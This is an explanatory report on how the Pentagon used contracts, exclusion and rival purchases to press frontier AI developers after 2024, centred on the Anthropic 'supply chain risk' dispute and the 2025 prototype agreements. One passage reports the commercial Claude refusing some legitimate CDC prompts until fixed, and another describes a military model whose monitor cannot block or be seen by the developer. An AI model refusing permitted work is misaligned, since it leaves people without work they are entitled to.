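# Defense agencies' contracting leverage over frontier AI developers since 2024

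## What defense agencies buy from AI developers, and what counts as leverage

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. Since 2024 they have dropped their bans on military use and begun selling to the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War). In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use their models for anything the law allows. OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon excluded it as a "supply chain risk". The dispute raised the question of whether the government's main leverage over these companies lies with its regulators or its national-security buyers.

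The Pentagon's contracts with the leading AI developers are modest by defense standards. The four it awarded in mid-2025 had ceilings of $200 million each. By comparison, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, counts at least $75 billion that the Pentagon has allocated to AI-driven programs since 2016, much of it for surveillance, targeting and autonomous weapons.

### What the military uses language models for

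A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text. It answers questions, summarizes documents and writes computer code. When engineers connect it to other software, it can also act as an "agent" and carry out tasks by itself. Most military users use language models at a desk, and GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, offers them commercial chatbots. *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a War Department press release of May 1, 2026, reported that the platform had more than 1.3 million users after five months.

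That figure counts people who have used the platform, and says little about how much they would miss it. One official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that 20 minutes at home with a paid subscription to Claude, Anthropic's model, produced as much as four hours on government systems. The same official complained of being unable to build agents on GenAI.mil. (The press release counts hundreds of thousands of them.)

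Much of the classified work runs through the Maven Smart System, which the data-analytics contractor Palantir built. More than 100,000 personnel use it (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). It puts drone video, satellite images, radar and intelligence reports on one map. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the steps of a strike. Image-recognition software draws a yellow box around a possible target. An officer selects it, compares the available aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, gives the order, and watches the result on the same screen.

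A language model supports the work around those steps. Analysts can ask it about the battlefield in plain English, have it work through documents, or have it look for patterns across thousands of detections and propose courses of action. It also helps staff with the rules on which intelligence they may share with allies.

How much language models add to Maven is hard to determine. CSIS cites an anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency who estimated that they make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. A better-documented saving came from exercises in 2023 and 2024, when about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000. That saving probably owes little to frontier language models, because Palantir only announced in November 2024 that it would bring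 Claude to classified networks, and Anthropic was the first frontier developer there. This matters for later bargaining because the Pentagon would lose only part of Maven if it lost one developer's model.

US forces still used the system in the 2026 war on Iran. They struck more than 13,000 targets, and AI tools helped them synthesize intelligence, rank targets and put together strike packages, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that senior officials said Maven also helped choose the weapons. Commanders insist that AI supports the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to hitting it, but does not control it, according to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. Anthropic's restriction on fully autonomous weapons concerns the same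 boundary between support and control.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes Thunderforge, a project that the Pentagon awarded to Scale AI, Microsoft and the weapons maker Anduril in March 2025. It is meant to draft operations plans and orders and test them in automated war games. Maven now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026), a report on the Pentagon's AI chief. Less public information is available about cyber operations. The Foreign Policy article predicts that militaries will adopt agents for offensive cyber work, maintenance and logistics over the next few years.

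### How a model reaches military users

A developer can sell to the Pentagon directly. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) is in charge of these purchases and signed the four contracts of 2025. The administration renamed it the Super Intelligence Office in autumn 2026, according to Vincent (2026) in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*. GenAI.mil, a Pentagon portal, is an example of direct supply. It offered Google's Gemini first and added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on August 31, 2026, according to Vincent (2026) in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

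The Pentagon can also get a model through a cloud company whose servers it has already approved. According to Drinkall's list of US defense programs, OpenAI's GPT-4o gained clearance for classified use on Microsoft's government cloud in January 2025, and Claude ran on a combination of Amazon's cloud and Palantir's software.

The most important route to a model in the 2026 dispute was through a contractor's product. Maven users work in Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, which passes their questions to an underlying model, in this case Claude. Mathews (2026), writing in Fortune, called Palantir the main channel through which the Pentagon used Claude. Scale AI went further and adapted Meta's Llama 3 into its own military model, Defense Llama.

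The sales route affects how much each side can see and whom it can pressure. A developer that sells through a contractor may know little about how soldiers use its model. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* cites reports that Anthropic asked the Pentagon how it was using Claude, and that the question made officials fear the company might try to limit their use. The Pentagon can pressure the contractor. Its designation of Anthropic requires all vendors to remove Claude from the products they use in Pentagon work.

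### Usage policies and security approvals

Each developer publishes a usage policy that sets out what customers may do with its models. It backs the policy with a safety stack, meaning the training, filters and monitoring that limit what a model will do. A contract can repeat the policy, loosen it for one customer or override it. A usage restriction is a limit on use written into either the policy or the contract. The "any lawful use" term, which some sources write as "all lawful purposes", overrides the policy by letting the government use a model for anything the law permits. Anthropic was reportedly willing to adapt its policy considerably for the Pentagon, but refused to do so for the two uses.

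Security approvals, by contrast, favor whichever supplier already has them. A classified network is a government computer network cleared for secret information. The US classifies secrets as confidential, secret or top secret, according to the German broadcaster DW. The Pentagon's Impact Level 6 networks hold information up to the secret level, and its Impact Level 7 networks hold more tightly restricted data, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). A model can run on a classified network only with official approval and after engineers have adapted it to the network's protections. In remarks that CSIS quotes, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gave this as the reason the department could not simply switch on other models after the break with Anthropic, and promised that "never again we'll be single-threaded with any one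 model".

The withdrawal of Claude gives a rough measure of the delay. In late February President Trump gave federal agencies six months to stop using it. On September 10 Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of classified work had moved, and that the Palantir part had moved months before. By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to BBC reporting in Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). Claude therefore stayed in some classified systems for about seven months after the government publicly broke with Anthropic, and it was reportedly used in the war on Iran during that time. Michael called the reliance on one model a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic". Each additional supplier the Pentagon approves makes the next break with a supplier quicker.

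### What counts as leverage

Leverage is an agency's ability to get a developer to do something it would not otherwise have done, by offering business, attaching conditions to it, withdrawing it or barring it. If a company signs a contract it wanted all along, the agency has not exercised leverage, however hard it pushed. Anyone claiming leverage therefore has to show what the agency wanted, what changed, and what the developer would have done anyway, which is the difficult part.

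| Form | What the agency does | What would show that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Inducement | Offers money, prestige or a way into classified work | The developer enters defense work, or relaxes its policy, when it would have stayed out without the offer |
| Contract terms | Makes the sale depend on a clause | The developer accepts a clause that it had resisted or would not give another customer |
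| Threat | Warns that it will cancel business or use its legal powers | The developer gives way before the agency acts |
| Exclusion | Bars the developer from its own work, and perhaps from its contractors' | The developer changes its terms to get back in, or others yield to avoid the same treatment |
| Replacement | Buys from a rival | The developer softens its terms to win the business back |

Inducement is the easiest kind of leverage to overrate. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, started from the fact that commercial industry pays for most AI development, so the Pentagon has to attract suppliers. Bowne surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms and found that they already considered the Pentagon an attractive customer, despite its contracting rules. The firms were of all sizes,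 so the finding applies only loosely to OpenAI or Google, but it suggests that some developers moved toward defense work after 2024 without needing encouragement.

Secrecy makes the contract terms hard to assess. In a July 2026 letter to the defense secretary, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon had released almost nothing about its agreements with eight companies beyond the phrase "lawful operational use". She asked whether the Pentagon had offered any of the eight narrower language than it had offered Anthropic. Without an answer, outsiders can't tell how much each company changed its position.

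Threats are easier to document. In mid-February 2026, a senior official told reporters that the Pentagon was considering cutting Anthropic off, while it pressed four developers to allow use of their models for "all lawful purposes" (Axios, *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). The exclusion followed on February 27, and a federal appeals court upheld it in September (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Even a severe punishment of this kind fails as leverage over a company that accepts the loss and keeps its terms, but it may still influence competitors.

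Similarly, an agency that buys elsewhere may get everything it wanted without changing the company that refused. Warren's letter cites reporting that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to drop its reservations, which would make the deals a form of pressure. The Pentagon's stated purpose was to avoid dependence on one vendor, which is credible given that removing Claude took seven months. The deals could have served both purposes.

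All five forms differ from regulation. A regulator sets general rules that bind every company in its field, including those that want nothing from the government. A customer's terms bind only a company that wants the sale, and mostly cover only what the customer buys. For example, a Pentagon contract governs military use of Gemini but not the public's version. A customer can act faster than a regulator because it can privately ask one company for one thing, without a new law. Unlike ordinary customers, the Pentagon can also bar its contractors from using a supplier in covered work.

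In 2026, the Pentagon, as a customer, wanted fewer limits on the technology, whereas a regulator would more often want more. The Pentagon argued that defense software must be available for every lawful purpose. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic*, Anthropic argued that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights.

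### Google and Project Maven in 2018

Project Maven is a useful baseline because the Pentagon's money did not persuade Google to renew its contract. The program, from which the Maven Smart System later grew, began in 2017 as an effort to have AI sort drone footage. Google won a contract that September through an intermediary, ECS Federal, in order to conceal its involvement, according to The Intercept (2018). When the news broke in March 2018, executives played the deal down as worth $9 million, although the company internally expected it to grow to $250 million a year. The deal was also part of a larger push to sell cloud services to the government, according to Bloomberg's *Google Won't Renew Pentagon AI Drone Deal After Staff Backlash* (2018).

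*Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) reports that about 4,000 employees signed a letter saying that Google "should not be in the business of war". Nearly a dozen resigned. On June 1 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019. She said the backlash had been bad for the company, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018).

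The evidence is fairly clear on all three questions. The Pentagon wanted Google to stay, and Google's own forecast suggests it would otherwise have stayed and expanded its work. It left, so staff pressure outweighed the inducement to stay. The staff's victory was limited, because Google worked to the end of the contract and did not rule out other military AI work. The Pentagon still got its system, with Palantir taking over as the main industry partner.

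Eight years later, nearly 600 Google employees, eventually growing to about a thousand, signed a letter against a classified deal on "any lawful purpose" terms, but Google went ahead. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, attributes the different outcome partly to causes that have little to do with defense buyers. Layoffs had weakened employees' bargaining position, and a former employee who resigned over Maven said that Google had since closed many of the internal mailing lists employees had used to organize. Google could also point to rivals that had signed similar terms. It had removed its public pledge against weapons work in February 2025, a year before the Pentagon's confrontation with Anthropic.

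### Timeline, 2024 to December 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | OpenAI removes the ban on military use from its usage policy | Drinkall |
| November 2024 | Palantir announces that it will bring Claude to classified networks | CSIS |
| February 2025 | Google removes its pledge not to develop AI for weapons | Nolan |
| June–July 2025 | The CDAO signs contracts of up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI | Drinkall; Congressional Research Service |
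| February 15, 2026 | News breaks that the Pentagon may cut Anthropic off | Axios |
| February 27, 2026 | President Trump orders agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directs the supply chain risk designation | Congressional Research Service |
| May 1, 2026 | The Pentagon announces agreements with eight companies for its classified networks, without Anthropic | War Department |
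| September 2026 | A federal appeals court upholds the exclusion of Anthropic | Reuters |
| Early October 2026 | News breaks that the Pentagon has stopped using Anthropic's tools | Prensa Libre |
| November 2026 | The former CDAO, now the Super Intelligence Office, declines to confirm who runs the Maven Smart System | Vincent |

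## How developers ended their bans on military use

Between January 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all loosened their rules on defense work. Only OpenAI and Meta had a general ban on military use. Google had pledged not to build weapons or certain surveillance tools. Anthropic's policy prohibited weapons and "battlefield management applications" but had no general ban on selling to armed forces.

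### What each company changed

OpenAI was the first of these developers to end its ban. Until January 10, 2024, its usage policy prohibited "activity that has high risk of physical harm", and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). The rewritten policy prohibited using the service "to harm yourself or others" and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example, but no longer mentioned "military and warfare". OpenAI did not announce the deletion, and the changelog entry for that day in its *Usage policies* mentions only clearer policies and "more service-specific guidance".

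OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix first told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply. In a later email, Felix said more specifically that OpenAI wanted to take on some national security work, such as building cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In the version of the statement that Verdict published, OpenAI said it was "already working with DARPA" and that it was unclear whether the old wording allowed such projects. So OpenAI had begun at least one small military project before it changed the policy.

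Felix said that nobody, including the military, could use OpenAI's technology to develop or use weapons, injure people or destroy property. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, told The Intercept that the new wording could still let OpenAI support military operations as long as it avoided weapons development, narrowly defined. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written with OpenAI researchers about the risks of military use, thought the company had put legality ahead of safety.

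It is unclear how much OpenAI's old ban restrained military use. In 2023 the company would not say whether it would enforce the ban against the Pentagon, and some US military personnel already seemed to be using custom versions of ChatGPT to speed up paperwork.

Anthropic kept its general rules but allowed itself to make exceptions for governments. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), in force from September 2023, barred customers from designing or using weapons. It also barred businesses from covertly tracking or targeting people, and listed battlefield management as an example. The *Usage Policy* (2024), effective June 6, 2024, repeated those bans but added a clause letting Anthropic sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that adapted the restrictions to the customer's "public mission and legal authorities", provided that Anthropic judged the safeguards adequate.

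Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* described the company's first exceptions. Selected agencies could use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence where the law allowed, for example to uncover sabotage campaigns or to spot military preparations early enough for diplomacy to work. Use for weapons, disinformation, censorship and malicious cyber operations remained prohibited. The exceptions applied only to models at "AI Safety Level 2", a tier on Anthropic's risk scale, so a more dangerous model would need a new decision.

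Anthropic later went further. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts in the company's lawsuit against the Pentagon. By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for contractors that supplied Claude to the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

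Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) states that the company's general policy had always prohibited these two uses as well. This claim is fair in substance, because a ban on using weapons covers autonomous ones, but the 2023 text names neither use. The two restrictions Anthropic defended in 2026 were what remained of a much broader ban.

Anthropic also had to change the model, since an exception in a contract is of little use if the model still refuses the request. It used feedback from national security agencies to build a separate version, Claude Gov, that is less likely to refuse work with classified documents or military operations. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov since March 2025. In 2025, the ordinary commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

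Meta also made an exception to its ban. Its license for Llama, a family of models that anyone could download, prohibited use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". On November 4, 2024, Meta announced that US defense and national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama. The ban still applied to everyone else. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that American open models served the interests of the United States and other democracies in their competition with China. He also wrote that governments should use the technology ethically and within international law, a broad standard that ruled out few specific uses.

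Three days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to China's army had built a military chatbot on an older Llama model. The license had not stopped them, because anyone who has downloaded a model can run it without Meta's knowledge. In practice the ban constrained only those who took license terms seriously, and American defense contractors were probably among the most careful to follow them.

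Google's pledge dated from 2018 and the revolt over Project Maven, which Nolan says left the company wary of any defense project. Google had listed four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy:

- technology likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and any technology "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people"
- surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms"
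- technology whose purpose conflicts with international law and human rights

The same document promised that Google would go on working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

On February 4, 2025, Google replaced its entire list of prohibited AI uses with a promise of "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep its AI in line with users' goals, social responsibility, international law and human rights (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025). Its product terms still banned some uses, including illegal ones.

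Google's *Responsible AI*, the blog post that accompanied the change, cited a "global competition taking place for AI leadership". It argued that democracies should lead, and that companies that share their values should work with governments on AI that "supports national security". The post did not mention that Google had removed its old commitments, and Senator Markey's office criticized this omission in its *Letter to Google on AI Principles Revisions*.

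### Partnerships with defense contractors

Permission to sell did not put a model on a military network. For that, developers turned to companies that the Pentagon already used.

Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services announced their partnership on November 7, 2024. Anthropic supplied Claude, and Amazon supplied the government cloud. Palantir supplied the software in which analysts would use the model and an environment already approved for secret data. It also had many military and intelligence customers. Amazon had already begun offering two Claude models in its marketplace for US intelligence agencies earlier that year.

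Anthropic would have needed much longer to reach classified networks by itself. The Pentagon's security agency vetted the company for 18 months before clearing it for top secret work, and Anthropic did not receive its first direct contract with the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) until July 2025.

OpenAI's partnership with Anduril, announced on December 4, 2024, was closer to combat. Anduril makes drones, sensors and the software that connects them. They planned to combine OpenAI's models with Anduril's data on drone attacks so that soldiers could detect and assess incoming drones faster. OpenAI presented this as defensive work that protected US personnel and complied with its policy. Suchman had predicted something like it eleven months earlier. A system that helps soldiers decide which drone to shoot down is part of using a weapon, though it is arguably not a weapon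 itself.

Meta's list of partners was the longest, and included Lockheed Martin, Booz Allen, Palantir, Anduril and Scale AI. Meta gave the contractors a free model that they could adapt and run on their own computers. The contractors supplied the engineers, military data and customers. Some of the work was mundane, such as Oracle's use of Llama to interpret aircraft maintenance records.

These arrangements made it hard for developers to see how the military used their models. Anthropic's 2024 policy warned ordinary customers that a safety team would monitor for violations and could cut off offenders. Automated safeguards on the commercial Claude can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes step in. Claude Gov has only a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot block anything, so Anthropic has no direct view of what the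 Pentagon does with the model and no technical means of enforcing its policy for Pentagon work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California therefore called that policy "a purely contractual limit".

Developers' limited knowledge of how the military uses their models is partly due to secrecy, which would also affect a developer selling directly to a classified network. Selling through an intermediary makes the problem worse. The platform partner agreed to Anthropic's policy and deals with the users, so Anthropic has to go through the partner for information, as it reportedly did when it asked Palantir about the US operation in Venezuela. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* reports that even after the dispute had made military use of Claude a public issue, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could not tell Bloomberg whether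 the military had used the company's tools in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. Meta's position is weaker still, because it does not host the copies of Llama that contractors run.

This may help explain why the Pentagon tolerated Anthropic's restrictions for so long. A restriction does little to constrain the buyer when the seller cannot check compliance, at least until the seller starts asking how its product is used.

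### Staff objections

Employees at Google and OpenAI objected, with very little effect. On May 16, 2024, nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter urging Google to end its contracts with military organizations. They were about 5% of DeepMind's workforce, according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts*. They were particularly concerned about Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract with Israel, and argued that such work broke Google's AI principles. The Decoder's *Dispute over AI ethics* reports that they wanted Google to cut off military users and set up new oversight.

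Google answered that Nimbus was not aimed at "highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence services". One signatory told TIME that this was "so specifically unspecific" that staff were no better informed. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, responded to the letter at a staff meeting in June. About eight months later, Google deleted the principles the signatories had relied on. Parul Koul, a Google engineer and president of the Alphabet Workers Union, complained in the union's *Statement from AWU-CWA Regarding Google Abandoning Its AI Ethics* (2025) that the company had not consulted its employees.

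Some OpenAI employees questioned the Anduril deal on internal message boards, the Washington Post reported in December 2024. They asked how the company could be sure the military would use the technology only against drones, and not against aircraft with people on board, but OpenAI went ahead with the deal.

The DeepMind employees who signed the letter had a harder task than the Maven campaigners of 2018, who targeted a single contract. The DeepMind group was far smaller and wanted Google to give up a whole class of customers. The 2018 campaign led to Google's pledge, which lasted almost seven years, but the pledge was a voluntary company policy that Google could delete without anyone else's approval.

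### Was it leverage?

The order of events suggests a looser link between defense contracts and these policy changes than a direct exchange. If agencies had offered contracts in return for the changes, there should be signs of an offer before each one.

| Developer | Government work before the change | Policy change | Next major defense deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Cybersecurity project with DARPA | January 2024 | Anduril, December 2024 |
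| Anthropic | Preparations for government sales from 2023 | June 2024 | Palantir and Amazon, November 2024 |
| Meta | No major defense deal known | November 2024 | Contractors named in the same announcement |
| Google | US government cloud contracts; Air Force tests of DeepMind technology | February 2025 | CDAO contract, July 2025 |

OpenAI and Google already had some government work when they changed their policies, and Anthropic was preparing for such work. The bigger deals came afterward, or in Meta's case at the same time. This timing is consistent with companies getting ready for a market they wanted to enter.

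The prospect of defense business mattered. Anthropic would have had no reason to write a clause for government customers unless it expected to have some, and it spent heavily on security approvals before it had a direct Pentagon contract. OpenAI cited a project with a Pentagon agency when it explained its change. This is the best evidence of inducement in any of the four cases, but it is weak, because the project aimed to secure open-source software and OpenAI could have allowed it with a much narrower exception.

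Of the developers' decisions to allow military use, Meta's is the hardest to explain by money. Meta gave Llama away, so it stood to earn little directly from military users. It had more to gain politically in Washington, where the news about China's army had just made its open models look like a liability.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to end its ban, even without an offer from the Pentagon. Its main partner, Microsoft, had invested $13 billion in the company and resold its software. Microsoft was also a major defense contractor, which made a ban on military use awkward.

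The national security memorandum that President Biden signed on October 24, 2024 came too late to explain the first two changes. It told defense and intelligence agencies to adopt advanced AI faster and to make it easier for new suppliers to sell to them. An accompanying framework prohibited certain uses, such as taking humans out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. OpenAI had dropped its ban nine months before the memorandum, and Anthropic had added its clause in June. Meta's announcement came 11 days after the memorandum, and the Palantir partnership followed three days later. The three companies in that partnership could hardly have negotiated a classified deployment from scratch in two weeks, although the memorandum may have made both announcements easier to defend.

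Meta and Google both presented their decisions as helping democracies stay ahead of their rivals. Amodei made a similar argument in a statement Anthropic published in February 2026, writing that the company had "worked proactively" to supply defense agencies. Rivalry with China cannot by itself explain why four companies changed their policies within 13 months, because the argument was already familiar in 2018, when Google adopted its pledge. There is no reason to think these executives were insincere, though this is also the explanation that a company selling to the military would most want people to believe.

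Politics probably played a part at Google. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) notes that the change came weeks after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended President Trump's inauguration. But the other three companies had acted under President Biden, and Meta made its announcement the day before the 2024 election. The change of president therefore cannot explain the trend, though it may have influenced the timing of Google's decision.

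Competition among the developers fits the timing better. Each company that accepted military work made it less embarrassing for the next to do so. By February 2025 Google was the last of the four with a ban, and its pledge was keeping it out of work that its rivals could pursue. None of the companies has given competition as its reason, so this explanation is inferred from the order of events and the companies' commercial incentives.

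The Pentagon's conduct also suggests that it did not force the early changes. According to Anthropic, the department had not complained about the usage policy while working under it. The Pentagon's security agency granted Anthropic its top secret clearance with the restrictions in place, and the CDAO then awarded it a contract. The four developers were attracted to the defense market and changed their own rules to enter it. The evidence for 2024 and early 2025 does not show that any of them would have stayed out without an offer, so it remains unproven that offers induced them to enter.

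This still gave the Pentagon leverage, because by mid-2025 Anthropic had security clearances, a special model and a growing government business to lose. That fall, while the two sides were discussing a version of Claude for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all of its usage restrictions.

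## The 2025 Pentagon contracts

Anthropic had held a direct contract with the Pentagon for only a few months when the department told it to drop its usage restrictions in the fall of 2025. The CDAO awarded that contract on July 14, 2025, along with matching ones for Google and xAI. OpenAI had received one in mid-June. CDAO (2025) announced the four contracts together, each worth up to $200 million, and said the companies would develop AI agents for warfighting, intelligence and office work.

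The Pentagon did not specify the missions, Albon noted in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (2025). In its announcement, OpenAI emphasized milder uses, such as better health care for service members, easier analysis of purchasing data, and cyber defense. An OpenAI official quoted in Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) said that every use had to follow the company's usage policies, which prohibited developing or using weapons. If so, the Pentagon was at first bound by OpenAI's rules, as it had been by Anthropic's, and only later demanded permission for any lawful use.

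### How a prototype agreement works

All four contracts are prototype other transaction agreements. The Pentagon makes most of its purchases under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs how agencies invite bids, check prices and word their contracts. Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* explains that prototype agreements are just as binding, but much of the regulation does not apply to them. The two sides negotiate most of the terms themselves.

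The governing statute, 10 U.S.C. § 4022, allows these agreements for prototypes that would make the military more effective. A project normally qualifies if a "nontraditional" defense contractor does a significant part of the work, if all the main participants are small businesses or nontraditional contractors, or if private parties pay at least a third of the cost. A senior procurement official can approve exceptions.

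A company legally counts as a "nontraditional" defense contractor if, for at least a year, it has not worked on a Pentagon contract subject to the full federal cost accounting standards, which dictate how contractors record and allocate their costs. Firms that sell the Pentagon ordinary commercial products seldom have to meet those standards, so even a very large company can qualify. HigherGov's *HQ08832590013*, a contract database's entry for Google's agreement, lists both a large business and "non-traditional significant participation."

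The same entry shows that Google did not have to follow the cost accounting standards or file a plan for subcontracting work to small businesses. Companies with prototype agreements also avoid the usual requirement to certify their cost data and the standard patent clauses, and losing bidders have fewer ways to challenge an award.

Bowne concluded that AI firms wanted contracts they could negotiate, sign quickly and revise during the work, and recommended prototype agreements as the best existing tool. The CDAO's choice of prototype agreements fits that advice.

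Developers stand to gain more from the production contract that can follow a prototype than from the prototype itself. If the Pentagon picked the company competitively and the prototype succeeds, the law lets it award that company a production contract without a new competition. HigherGov lists the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreements as competed, so those three appear to meet the first condition. A small prototype therefore gives a developer a chance to become the established supplier, but the Pentagon has no duty to award the production contract.

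The two sides can also expand a prototype agreement by amending it. OpenAI's February 2026 deal for classified networks amended its 2025 agreement, and the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic broke down over a similar amendment. Each amendment is convenient for both sides but gives the Pentagon a chance to reopen terms it accepted at the start.

Most of this is hard for outsiders to follow. Poulson reports in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that USASpending.gov, the government's main public spending site, omits other transaction agreements. Another federal database did list them, but in late February 2026 its website began redirecting visitors to a site that requires a government login. Poulson also reports that a security researcher inserted fake $1 subcontracts to OpenAI into the official databases, so the published records need some care too.

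The CDAO did not fully answer when DefenseScoop asked whether and how it had vetted the models before the awards.

### How much money the Pentagon committed

The $200 million in the headlines was the most the Pentagon could spend under each agreement. The amount it obligated, or legally committed, was far smaller. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists obligations of $1,999,998 each for Anthropic, Google and a San Francisco company called AIQ Phase LLC. xAI evidently signed through AIQ Phase, since the CDAO announced xAI's award on the same day.

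| Developer | Ceiling | Committed, on the public record | Date of that record | End date given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $200 million | $1,999,999 | March 31, 2026 | June 2027 |
| Anthropic | $200 million | $1,999,998 | August 15, 2025 | July 2027 |
| Google | $200 million | $1,999,998 | August 15, 2025 | July 2027 |
| xAI | $200 million | $1,999,998 | July 14, 2025 | July 2026 (estimate) |

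The end dates differ because the Pentagon estimated in its notice that all the work would finish in July 2026. Anthropic said its agreement would last two years, which matches the dates HigherGov lists in *HQ08832590014*.

The four commitments total just under $8 million, or 1% of the combined ceilings. Breaking Defense had contrasted OpenAI's one-year award with the many Pentagon technology contracts that have huge advertised totals, run for years and guarantee only a small fraction of the money. That contrast no longer held by the end of March 2026, when, according to HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, the Pentagon had extended the award by a year and raised the committed sum by one dollar.

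That record is dated a month after OpenAI's agreement on classified networks, so the expansion had apparently brought no new money under this contract by then. The entries for Anthropic and Google are older and may not include later payments. The Pentagon can also pay a developer through other contracts or through a company such as Palantir, so the $8 million is the minimum it spent on these models.

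The Pentagon had actually committed $2 million, but even the full $200 million ceiling would have been minor for Anthropic. Spread evenly over eight quarters, the ceiling comes to $25 million a quarter, or about 1.8% of Anthropic's $1.4 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2025. A year later, quarterly revenue was $17 billion, according to the company's November 2026 securities filing, and the share would have been about 0.15%.

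Fortune (2026) reached a similar view when the government canceled Anthropic's contract in February 2026. It compared the $200 million contract with the $18 billion or more that the company expected to earn that year and concluded that the loss would not do much financial harm. This overstated the contract's relative size because the $200 million was a ceiling for two years, while the $18 billion was revenue for one. Breaking Defense calculated that OpenAI's whole contract ceiling was 2% of the $10 billion in annual revenue that the company claimed in June 2025, or 1% for each of the two years.

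Sums like these are a poor explanation for a policy change at either company. If the contracts gave the Pentagon leverage, it came from the other benefits the developers got, or from what they hoped to get later.

### What the released files show

The best evidence of what else the two sides exchanged is more than 400 pages of contract documents. The Intercept obtained them by suing the Pentagon under the Freedom of Information Act and reported on them in September 2026. They include the 2025 agreements with all four developers and some later amendments, many of them heavily redacted.

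Besides covering software, each agreement provides for the Pentagon and the developer to share information with each other. The Pentagon could give the developers test data built around military tasks, briefings on its missions and the threats it faces, and its plans for adopting AI. The developers would comment on those plans and brief officials on how their models performed, what customers might soon do with them, and how they expected the technology to develop. Google agreed to report on adversaries' AI techniques and to hold seminars on responsible use.

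The developers also promised "risk forecasting", which meant predicting the dangers of upcoming models and features so that they would not surprise the Pentagon. Engineers and policy staff from all four companies were to work through simulated scenarios with officials in tabletop exercises. The Pentagon thus secured a promise of early information about what the leading developers were building, for about $2 million each plus the prospect of more.

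Khlaaf, the safety engineer who had criticized OpenAI's policy change in 2024, objects to the forecasting. She argues that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess their own products, and that they have so far offered little evidence for their forecasts and favored speculative dangers that suit the industry. She would rely on independent assessments instead. The conflict is real and extends to the advice on strategy, because the developers were helping to shape the plans of a customer that would then buy from them. But only a developer can give advance notice of a model it has not released, so independent testers could check the forecasts once they had access but could hardly replace them.

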